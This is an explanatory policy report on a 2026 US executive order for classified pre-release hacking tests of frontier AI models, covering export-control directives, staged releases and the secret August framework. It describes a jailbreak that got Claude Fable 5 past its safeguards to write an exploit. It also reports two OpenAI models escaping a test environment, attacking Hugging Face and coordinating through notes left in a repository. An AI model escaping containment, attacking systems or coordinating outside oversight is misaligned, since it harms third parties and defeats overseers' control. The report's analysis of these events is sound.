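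The order also doesn't provide for appeals. Under Section 5(c), it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Executive orders commonly include such a clause, and it does not take away rights that people have under other laws. But if Northgate thinks the NSA has misjudged Heron, the order gives it nobody else to ask. Northgate can withdraw from the process, with the risks that involves. A rival wouldn't have even that option if the NSA were too lenient with Northgate, and it probably wouldn't find out.

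The order doesn't require anyone to report to Congress on the tests or publish anything about them, even the number of models tested. Members of Congress can still ask for briefings, but the administration would have to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at what the order leaves unspecified, such as what counts as a covered frontier model, and who does what to build the benchmark and with what resources. The order provides no new money, so the agencies must pay for the tests from their existing budgets.

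The order doesn't mention retesting models, though companies often update them after launch. It directs officials to "maintain" the benchmark, which implies that they will revise it, but it doesn't specify how often.

### The draft that Trump did not sign

The White House was working on the order by late April. Officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), published on May 5. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block their release, which is roughly how the order turned out. ONCD was developing a separate plan that would have required the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments could use them. That plan would have been stricter in that testing was mandatory, but it would have covered only governments'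 own use of AI.

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21. He called off the signing at the last minute, after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to its clients (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). He seems to have found the draft too close to regulation.

The main change before he signed the order on June 2 was a shorter access period. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware, and the final order allows up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The drafters also added the Commerce Department late in the process. The White House's lawyers were still involved after the canceled ceremony. A government list of withheld records includes a seven-page draft dated May 24, with a discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's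 Office of Legal Counsel, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

Companies fought over the number of days, probably because of how short their lead is. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, so a 90-day wait, followed by another stage for trusted partners, could have used up close to half of that lead. But the shorter period leaves testers less time to bring out a model's full ability.

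The cut from 90 days to 30 therefore looks like a real but limited concession. Trump kept the classified benchmark, the trusted partners and the NSA's role. Compliance would have been voluntary at 90 days, as it is at 30, so the cut affects what the government asks for more than what it can require.

### What is known about the August framework

The officials finished the framework on time. The seven-page document, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the government's list. The administration has refused to release it, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The order does not classify the framework itself, but a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework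 behind closed doors*, 2026).

Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people who were briefed on a White House meeting on August 4. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies there, and those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, a Fortune newsletter. The accounts mostly agree, but they may share some sources.

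According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers frontier models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art capabilities" nor "national security risks" is clearly defined. Ramkumar's sources said more specifically that coverage depended on a model's cybersecurity and hacking capabilities, as measured by benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to have to deal with the government, while SpaceX and Meta might not.

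This is narrower than the order, which refers only to "AI models" and a threshold. "State-of-the-art" is also an odd standard for a security risk because it changes as models improve. A model that could break into a bank in August 2026 could still do so a year later, when it may no longer be state-of-the-art. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem. The framework may use both, but nobody has reported how they fit together.

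The government would keep the models under review in high-security environments and log in detail who used them, Axios reported. Officials from several offices would conduct the reviews. The administration encouraged companies to send models that were as close to release as possible. This makes the results more likely to apply to the finished product, but it leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find. Semafor had reported before the meeting that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way.

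Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a serious burden for a company that uses its unreleased models internally. But the order calls for protections against insider risk when the government has a model, so the limit could instead apply to federal employees.

The framework leaves out open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. In the POLITICO story *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) confirmed the exemption with three people familiar with the policy. According to Mitchell, officials told companies that the framework might later cover open models.

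The exemption for open models is hard to defend on security grounds. A test before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. The best defense is that open models are not yet as capable, but a capability threshold would already exclude the weak ones without a special exemption. The gap in capability is still a good reason not to worry much about most open models today. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for instance, did much worse than the top American models in CAISI's simulated attack.

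Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit their models anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models like Kimi K3, and that restricting their use in the United States was a separate fight. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution concluded that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese models.

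The exemption means that American companies that make open models avoid a review, but some of these companies fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", Nolan reported.

**What companies were told.** Two of Mitchell's sources said some companies felt they had received little guidance, while others said this was because the framework would change along with the technology. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) also reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. In mid-October, Conner's list of open questions still included which models were covered and the sharing of models with foreign governments.

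### What a hacking test leaves out

The classified benchmark measures only hacking ability. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) likewise describes the tests as assessments of offensive cyber capabilities. Biden's order also covered weapons of mass destruction and escape from human control. CAISI still tests for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but a bad result in those tests does not make a model a covered frontier model.

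This gap may be smaller than it looks for general-purpose models. The models that are best at hacking tend to be among the best at everything else, so a hacking threshold will probably cover most of the ones that could help someone make a weapon. It won't cover a specialized model that is poor at hacking, such as one trained mainly on biological data, which could still be very useful to someone designing a virus. Biden's order addressed this by setting a lower threshold for such models.

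The benchmark also measures only what a model can do when asked, not what it does unprompted. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, Mitchell reported. OpenAI's researchers traced the episode to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, according to an account that Nolan summarized. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

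A hacking benchmark would presumably have shown that these models were capable of such an attack, but not that they would carry one out on a real company. It would also have come too late, because at least one of the models was unreleased and OpenAI was still testing it. If companies submit models only when they are nearly ready for launch, the government's review begins after the developer has already been running the model for months. Nolan notes that many earlier proposals for governing AI have overlooked this internal use.

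Testing only for hacking ability has some advantages. Hacking was the most obvious danger after Mythos, and it is comparatively easy to measure because an attack on a test network either works or doesn't, whereas testers can't safely test a model's instructions for making a pathogen. The government could also extend the system later. A researcher at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, wrote that although the order focuses on cybersecurity, it starts to build the institutions that will be needed as AI improves. But adding biology would probably require agencies that know more about it than the NSA does, and section 3 of the order gives the health and energy departments no named role.

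### The case for outside assessors

The NSA's director may both set the threshold and decide which models are above it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch mistakes. The NSA could set the threshold too high and let dangerous models through, set it too low and hold up harmless ones, or run the tests badly and underestimate a model's hacking ability. Because the benchmark and the results are secret, outsiders would have trouble noticing any of these mistakes.

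The NSA also has its own interest in these models, because it hacks foreign targets to collect intelligence. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that wants to use a model may not be the best judge of how soon others should have it. There is no evidence that this interest has affected a decision, but secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

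Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. These are private or university-run organizations that do long-term research for a government agency, which pays for most of their work. The proposal names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
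- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. This gives them an advantage over commercial testers. The Federation complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by developers or by vendors the developers choose.

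Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government use. In FedRAMP, an outside assessor tests a service, and federal officials then decide whether to authorize it.

The order requires the NSA's director to consult officials from the White House and CISA, which the administration could call a check. But these officials don't have to run their own tests, and they all work for the same president. The administration could also argue that the NSA has some of the best hackers in the world and that a second group would add little. This argument is more persuasive for the testing than for choosing the threshold, which depends on how much risk the country should accept as well as on technical skill.

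A harder objection is that the centers are independent of AI companies but not of the government. Liu counts their existing relationships with the testing agencies as an advantage, because the centers already have the contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. But a center that depends on Defense Department funding may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of that department, that the agency got something wrong. An assessor with a different sponsor, such as one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, might be freer to disagree. CAISI would be another option because it already runs hacking tests and belongs to a different department, though it would need more staff.

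Liu acknowledges that bringing in assessors would also take time and money, but considers this manageable. Time is the bigger problem, because an assessor that needed ten days with each model would use up a third of the government's 30 days. Giving more organizations access to an unreleased model would also create more places from which it could be stolen. Assessors could reduce both the delay and the risk of theft by checking the benchmark and the threshold once, and again whenever the NSA changes them, then repeating the tests on only a few of the models. That would catch a badly designed test, which could affect every decision the NSA makes, without adding a step to every launch.

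## How the government held back releases and chose early users in 2026

In June 2026, before the August framework existed, the government kept Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models from most people who wanted to use them, through an export-control directive to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI. Releases since August seem to have gone more smoothly, although the public knows little about how the government reviewed them.

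### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Fable was for general use, with protections meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work.

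At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before exporting either model or letting any foreign person use it, anywhere in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. It announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

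Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security problem. The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration believed Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the issue.

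Anthropic thought the finding was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tried on the same task could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those posed by other public models (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Testers, including some from the US government, had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch. No one had found a "universal" jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

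On this evidence, the directive looks disproportionate. A narrow jailbreak that gives people something they could already get from other models is a good reason to fix a filter, but not to withdraw the product from everyone. The government may have known more, but at the time it gave Anthropic only verbal evidence.

### Does using a model count as exporting it?

The directive was an "is informed" letter. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, can use such a letter to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of export controls of this kind.

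Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The other is part of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind most export controls, and allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation is an odd fit because Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and his letter required licenses for foreigners of every nationality, not only people from those countries.

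It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. Under the rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable only exchanges text with it and never sees the model's weights or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that the rules don't cover.

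Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by collecting a huge number of its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese companies do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot one. The essay also notes that a Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the government's list of controlled items, but Trump's BIS rescinded it in May 2025.

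The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23, using some of these arguments. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court is now less likely to decide the question.

Members of Congress also had questions. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a June 18 letter to Lutnick, described the action as a significant new use of export controls with consequences for the whole industry. In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the directive had received no interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an order making the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models had dangerous hacking abilities. Commerce then took two models offline worldwide over a hacking concern without a formal review by the NSA or anyone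 else.

### How the two models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg (republished in News Times, 2026). On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. About 100 organizations got access this way, according to Quartz (2026).

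The version with weaker safeguards came back first, while Fable, which had stronger safeguards, stayed offline. This order is understandable because the danger depends on who is using a model as well as on what it can do, and the government could check 100 known organizations but not Fable's millions of potential users.

On June 30, Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the standoff lasted 18 days.

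In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this about the old safeguards, the case for the directive was even weaker than it looked, but CAISI does not appear to have published its tests.

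The second change was a set of promises about the future. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic would:

- give government testers expanded early access to the models and their safeguards
- assign its own technical staff to work alongside the testers
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks
- provide computing power for government testing and research

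Some of this was already happening, and Anthropic presented the rest as its own proposal. But DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including proactively detecting and addressing security problems. The dispute was over one jailbreak, but it ended with Anthropic making commitments about models that didn't exist yet. Anthropic had little bargaining power because its best product was off the market.

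### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the directive against Anthropic. On June 24, chief executive Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The source said officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. In Techopedia's account, Lutnick reportedly called Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval.

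The government does not seem to have cited any law, but OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it began a limited preview for what it called "a small group of trusted partners". O'Brien reported that there were about 20 approved customers and that OpenAI did not name them. The limits applied to all three versions of GPT-5.6, from the flagship, Sol, to Luna, which was built to be fast and cheap.

It is not quite clear who picked the customers. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it only told officials who they were. But O'Brien described them as customers the Trump administration had approved, and Techopedia cites an internal memo that reportedly described approving access customer by customer.

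OpenAI's own tests suggested that Sol was less dangerous than the government feared. Sol found bugs in the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI admitted that such tests can't anticipate every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It still objected to the process, saying that it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders and should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI complied with the request because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks, and it hoped to work out a repeatable process with the administration.

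CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would launch that Thursday, and it did, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. The limited preview had lasted 13 days.

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

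### Releases since August

OpenAI itself delayed the release of its next major model, Astra. In early August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. That policy required OpenAI to slow development until it had better safeguards. According to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

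By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out a staged release in which a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities first, followed by members of the Daybreak Blue program. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organizations.

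Astra also went through a federal review. Altman called it a "productive process" in an interview with Lutnick, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Neither side seems to have said how long the review lasted, which agencies took part or what they found, and OpenAI's long post about preparing Astra for release doesn't mention it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3 for a limited set of organizations, and that OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days". OpenAI therefore planned a shorter wait for its customers than with GPT-5.6, although Astra was much better at hacking. It limited the most dangerous abilities to the smaller group of organizations.

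Anthropic split its next release in the same way. On September 1 it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). TechSpot said access to Mythos 5.1 ran through Anthropic's own trusted-access program. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to subscribers, developers and cloud customers, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2*. It is unclear whether the government reviewed that model before its release.

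None of these releases seems to have involved anything like the June directive, or a government request to keep a model from ordinary customers. This could be because the framework gave companies the repeatable process they had asked for, or because they now hold back their most dangerous versions without waiting for officials to ask. There is too little information about the reviews to tell, and both explanations may be true.

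### From company lists to GOLD EAGLE

Until the summer of 2026, AI companies chose their own early users. Anthropic gave out Mythos Preview through its own program, Project Glasswing. On June 2, the day Trump signed Order 14409, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organizations in over fifteen countries to the program, according to a copy of its home page. OpenAI had a Trusted Access program for cyber defenders and a group called Daybreak. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in the spring that OpenAI's approach would let more organizations, including local water utilities, use advanced AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*.

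When companies choose who gets early access, they may pick their best customers instead of the organizations that most need to fix their software. Anthropic and OpenAI both often included major business customers among their early users.

Order 14409 called for developers and the government to select trusted partners together. On July 17, CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had gone further and was dictating which organizations could use the latest models. According to Quartz's summary, companies would need Washington's approval before bringing partners into a launch. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that this also applied to the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak.

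The approvals would go through GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that section 2 of the order called for. The White House launched it the same week. Fixing flaws takes coordination. If a model finds a flaw in a program that thousands of hospitals use, for example, someone has to confirm it, tell the program's maker and get the fix to the hospitals before attackers find out.

Having the same body choose early users makes some sense, because the organizations that need to fix flaws are mostly the ones that should get the model first. But section 2 is separate from section 3, which covers trusted partners. If GOLD EAGLE can veto a company's choices, it has a power the order does not clearly give it.

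The White House gave CNBC the same denial it had given over GPT-5.6, saying that it doesn't approve releases and that working with the government is voluntary. CNBC's sources were unnamed, and in September OpenAI and Anthropic still described early access as something they ran themselves. The accounts are compatible if companies draw up the lists and officials then approve or change them. Something similar had already happened with Mythos 5. On June 30, after Commerce lifted the license requirement, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access for Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad.

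By September, companies wanted a place on the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, but the criteria were unclear to people outside the administration. Around the end of the Anthropic standoff, DW had noted that the administration had not revealed how it would vet organizations. The administration has also withheld emails that name some of the partners.

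### The British testers

The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, Politico reported on September 24. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House reportedly wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

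The request is defensible in principle. A model like Astra might find serious flaws in American systems, and every additional group with access is another possible source of leaks. But Britain is a close ally, and UK AISI and CAISI had published a joint assessment of a Chinese model only two months earlier.

The request could also make testing worse, since UK AISI has more staff than CAISI and a public record of finding vulnerabilities. If US testing takes up to 30 days and the company wants to launch right after, UK AISI may have little or no time to test the model before release. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before releasing the model on September 1. That may have been an early result of the same policy, but the reports about the White House request don't establish when it was made or which models it covered.

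### Were these steps voluntary?

The White House official was right that Order 14409 does not require anyone to get permission, but the claim that decisions rest "entirely" with companies was false for some releases that summer. Barely a week earlier, Anthropic had needed a license by law to let a foreigner use Fable, and Lutnick had chosen which organizations could use Mythos without one.

Whether a step was voluntary depends on whether the company could legally have refused, and on what refusing would probably have cost it.

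| Case | Government's action | Could the company legally refuse? | Was it voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Binding directive | No, unless a court blocked it | No |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | Request to limit customers | Apparently yes | In law, but under heavy pressure |
| Astra's delay, August | None known | Nobody is known to have asked | Yes |
| Astra's review, by early September | Review under the voluntary framework | Yes | Probably, though with June in mind |
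| British testers, September | Reported request to wait | Apparently yes | Unclear |

Anthropic did have some choice in the first case, because the directive covered only foreigners and the company shut off everyone. But it had no way of telling who was foreign, so leaving anyone's access on would have risked breaking the law with nearly every conversation.

GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. OpenAI treated its own situation as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), and it gave a business reason for agreeing. But it agreed two weeks after the government had taken its main rival's best models off the market. Lutnick had signed that directive, and he was the official who discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman. OpenAI could reasonably expect that if it refused, it might get a letter of its own. He did not have to make a threat for OpenAI to notice this. (Courts have rules on when government pressure becomes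 unlawful coercion, which a later section covers.)

OpenAI wrote that it was limiting the preview to a few partners at the government's request. Without that request, it would probably have released the model more widely on June 26. OpenAI had also taken its own precautions. It had spent weeks testing its safeguards, and it said that uncertainty about the model's abilities was one reason for a phased release.

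Astra's delay is a better example of a voluntary step, because OpenAI applied a policy it had first published in 2023 and told the government afterwards. The federal review of Astra may also have been voluntary, but a company's willingness to take part in September is weaker evidence of that than it would have been without the June directive.

After the events of June, OpenAI wanted a repeatable process that would not keep models from most users. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That would give the government more formal power than Order 14409 does, but limit how it could use that power.

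### The case for giving some users a head start

The main reason for staged access is to give defenders time. A browser maker or a power company that gets a model a few weeks early can find and fix some of the flaws in its systems before criminals can use the same model.

The government was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse Anthropic's and similar models, according to DW. Chinese models would not have been a full substitute, since even Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, fell well short of the top American models in CAISI's hacking tests. Holding back a top American model can therefore deny attackers hacking capabilities they can't easily get elsewhere.

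A limited release also lets the developer see how its safeguards work in practice. OpenAI planned to watch how the first testers used Astra, and to expand access once it was confident that the model helped defenders without leading to too much misuse.

These reasons apply better to some models than to others. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into working attacks during OpenAI's tests, so a staged release of its full abilities was clearly sensible. The same reasons justified limiting Mythos 5, which Anthropic was already doing before the directive. They hardly apply to the jailbreak of Fable, because weaker public models could do the same thing. GPT-5.6 falls in between, and it is hard to see why the cheap Luna model had to wait with Sol.

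Delay also hurts defenders who aren't on the list. A small hospital's security staff lost Fable in June along with everyone else, and suddenly losing both models weakened American allies' cyber defenses, Axios reported. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the US would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). When Kimi K3 came out in July, he wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." Sacks is a technology investor, but his basic point is fair. The longer a restriction lasts, the more it harms American users and the more time competitors have to catch up, while its benefit shrinks as defenders finish fixing the worst flaws.

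### Favoritism and the case for published criteria

Early access is worth a lot of money. A bank that gets a frontier model a month before its rivals do can use it to secure its systems and, unless the terms of access forbid it, perhaps to write software or analyze markets. Whoever chooses the early users can therefore reward friends or punish critics. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, told the AP in June that political appointees were "deciding who's in and who's out" without any law, process or oversight. A lawyer at FIRE, a free-speech group, called the restrictions a "power grab" in The National (2026).

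The government's treatment of the two companies invites suspicion. Anthropic had a bad relationship with the administration. The Pentagon had designated it a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and Anthropic had sued. Anthropic then received a binding order on a Friday evening, three days after a launch, whereas OpenAI talked with Lutnick before its launch.

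The administration may have treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently for reasons other than favoritism. Fable was already on sale when Amazon's report reached the government, so officials could not ask Anthropic to postpone the launch. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously. OpenAI also faced a substantial delay, as its customers waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, compared with the 18 days Fable was offline. Favoritism remains unproven, but the administration can't easily rule it out without published criteria.

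Large companies may benefit even if officials treat everyone in good faith, because they have the lobbyists and contacts to find out what the government wants. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes this argument about the August framework, which big developers had seen and most open-source developers had not. Nolan reported that critics feared the government was quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. The same problem applies to trusted partners, since a large bank can ask a contact at the Treasury how to get on the list, but a few volunteers who maintain widely used free software probably can't.

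In October, Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed a remedy in the Federation of American Scientists paper that also called for outside assessors. NIST would consult the heads of the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does, regardless of its size or connections.

Such a rule might, for instance, admit anyone who either maintains software that runs on at least a million computers or supplies power to at least half a million people, provided they can keep the model secure. The three volunteers would meet the size requirement, and if they couldn't meet the security requirement, they would know what to fix. A large retailer would not qualify just because it wanted better software and had good contacts in Washington.

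The usual arguments for keeping the selection criteria secret are weak. The government could publish the criteria without naming the partners. Names could help hackers choose whom to attack to steal a model, but hackers would learn almost nothing from a criterion such as "operates a power grid." Companies might exaggerate their importance to qualify, but they can already do that in private, where nobody else can check their claims.

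Even with published criteria, someone would still have to choose if 500 organizations qualified and a developer could safely support only 100. Officials might also need to add a partner quickly, for example when a model finds a flaw in a program nobody had thought important. They could keep this flexibility while recording a reason for each exception and publishing how many organizations applied and how many were accepted, by industry. This would make a pattern of favors easier to notice, though it would not stop a determined official from helping a friend.

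## What the government has disclosed about its testing framework, and the lawsuit to obtain it

The White House has confirmed that the August framework exists and that officials finished it on time, but has told the public almost nothing else about it. On September 1, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Two months later, the government replied that every page it had found was exempt.

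### What officials said in August

On August 3, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that officials were discussing next steps with industry. The official would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios. CBS News got the same confirmation that day, also without details.

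AI companies knew more about the framework than the public did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was dealing with "many more" companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that White House staff went through the text on August 4 with a group of companies that included Microsoft and several smaller firms.

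Even these companies, which had sent back edits to the draft, did not get to keep a copy of the final document. The White House did not let them scan or photograph it at the meeting, so they have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The companies' sources also said that the text has no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that a model causes before its release.

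Officials told the companies that the government would not publish the framework but would hold a public event later in August to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Some in the industry worried that firms that were not at the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

Both supporters and opponents of regulation objected. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, as calling the framework a rulebook that "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". In September, groups from both camps signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition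 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which urged the White House to release the framework but accepted that it might have to withhold some portions. The signers ranged from the liberal Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity.

The White House gave no public reason for the secrecy in August. Axios pointed out that Order 14409 doesn't require it to publish the framework. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process and the threshold, and many observers had expected the rest to be published.

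### What Congress asked for

On August 3, the day the news came out, five Senate Democrats wrote to six senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, about the testing of frontier models (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A press release from Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), criticized "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted the senators encouraging the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set in law.

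There is no sign that Congress has received the August framework. Protect Democracy said on September 1 that Congress had not seen it, and Democrats were still asking for it in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

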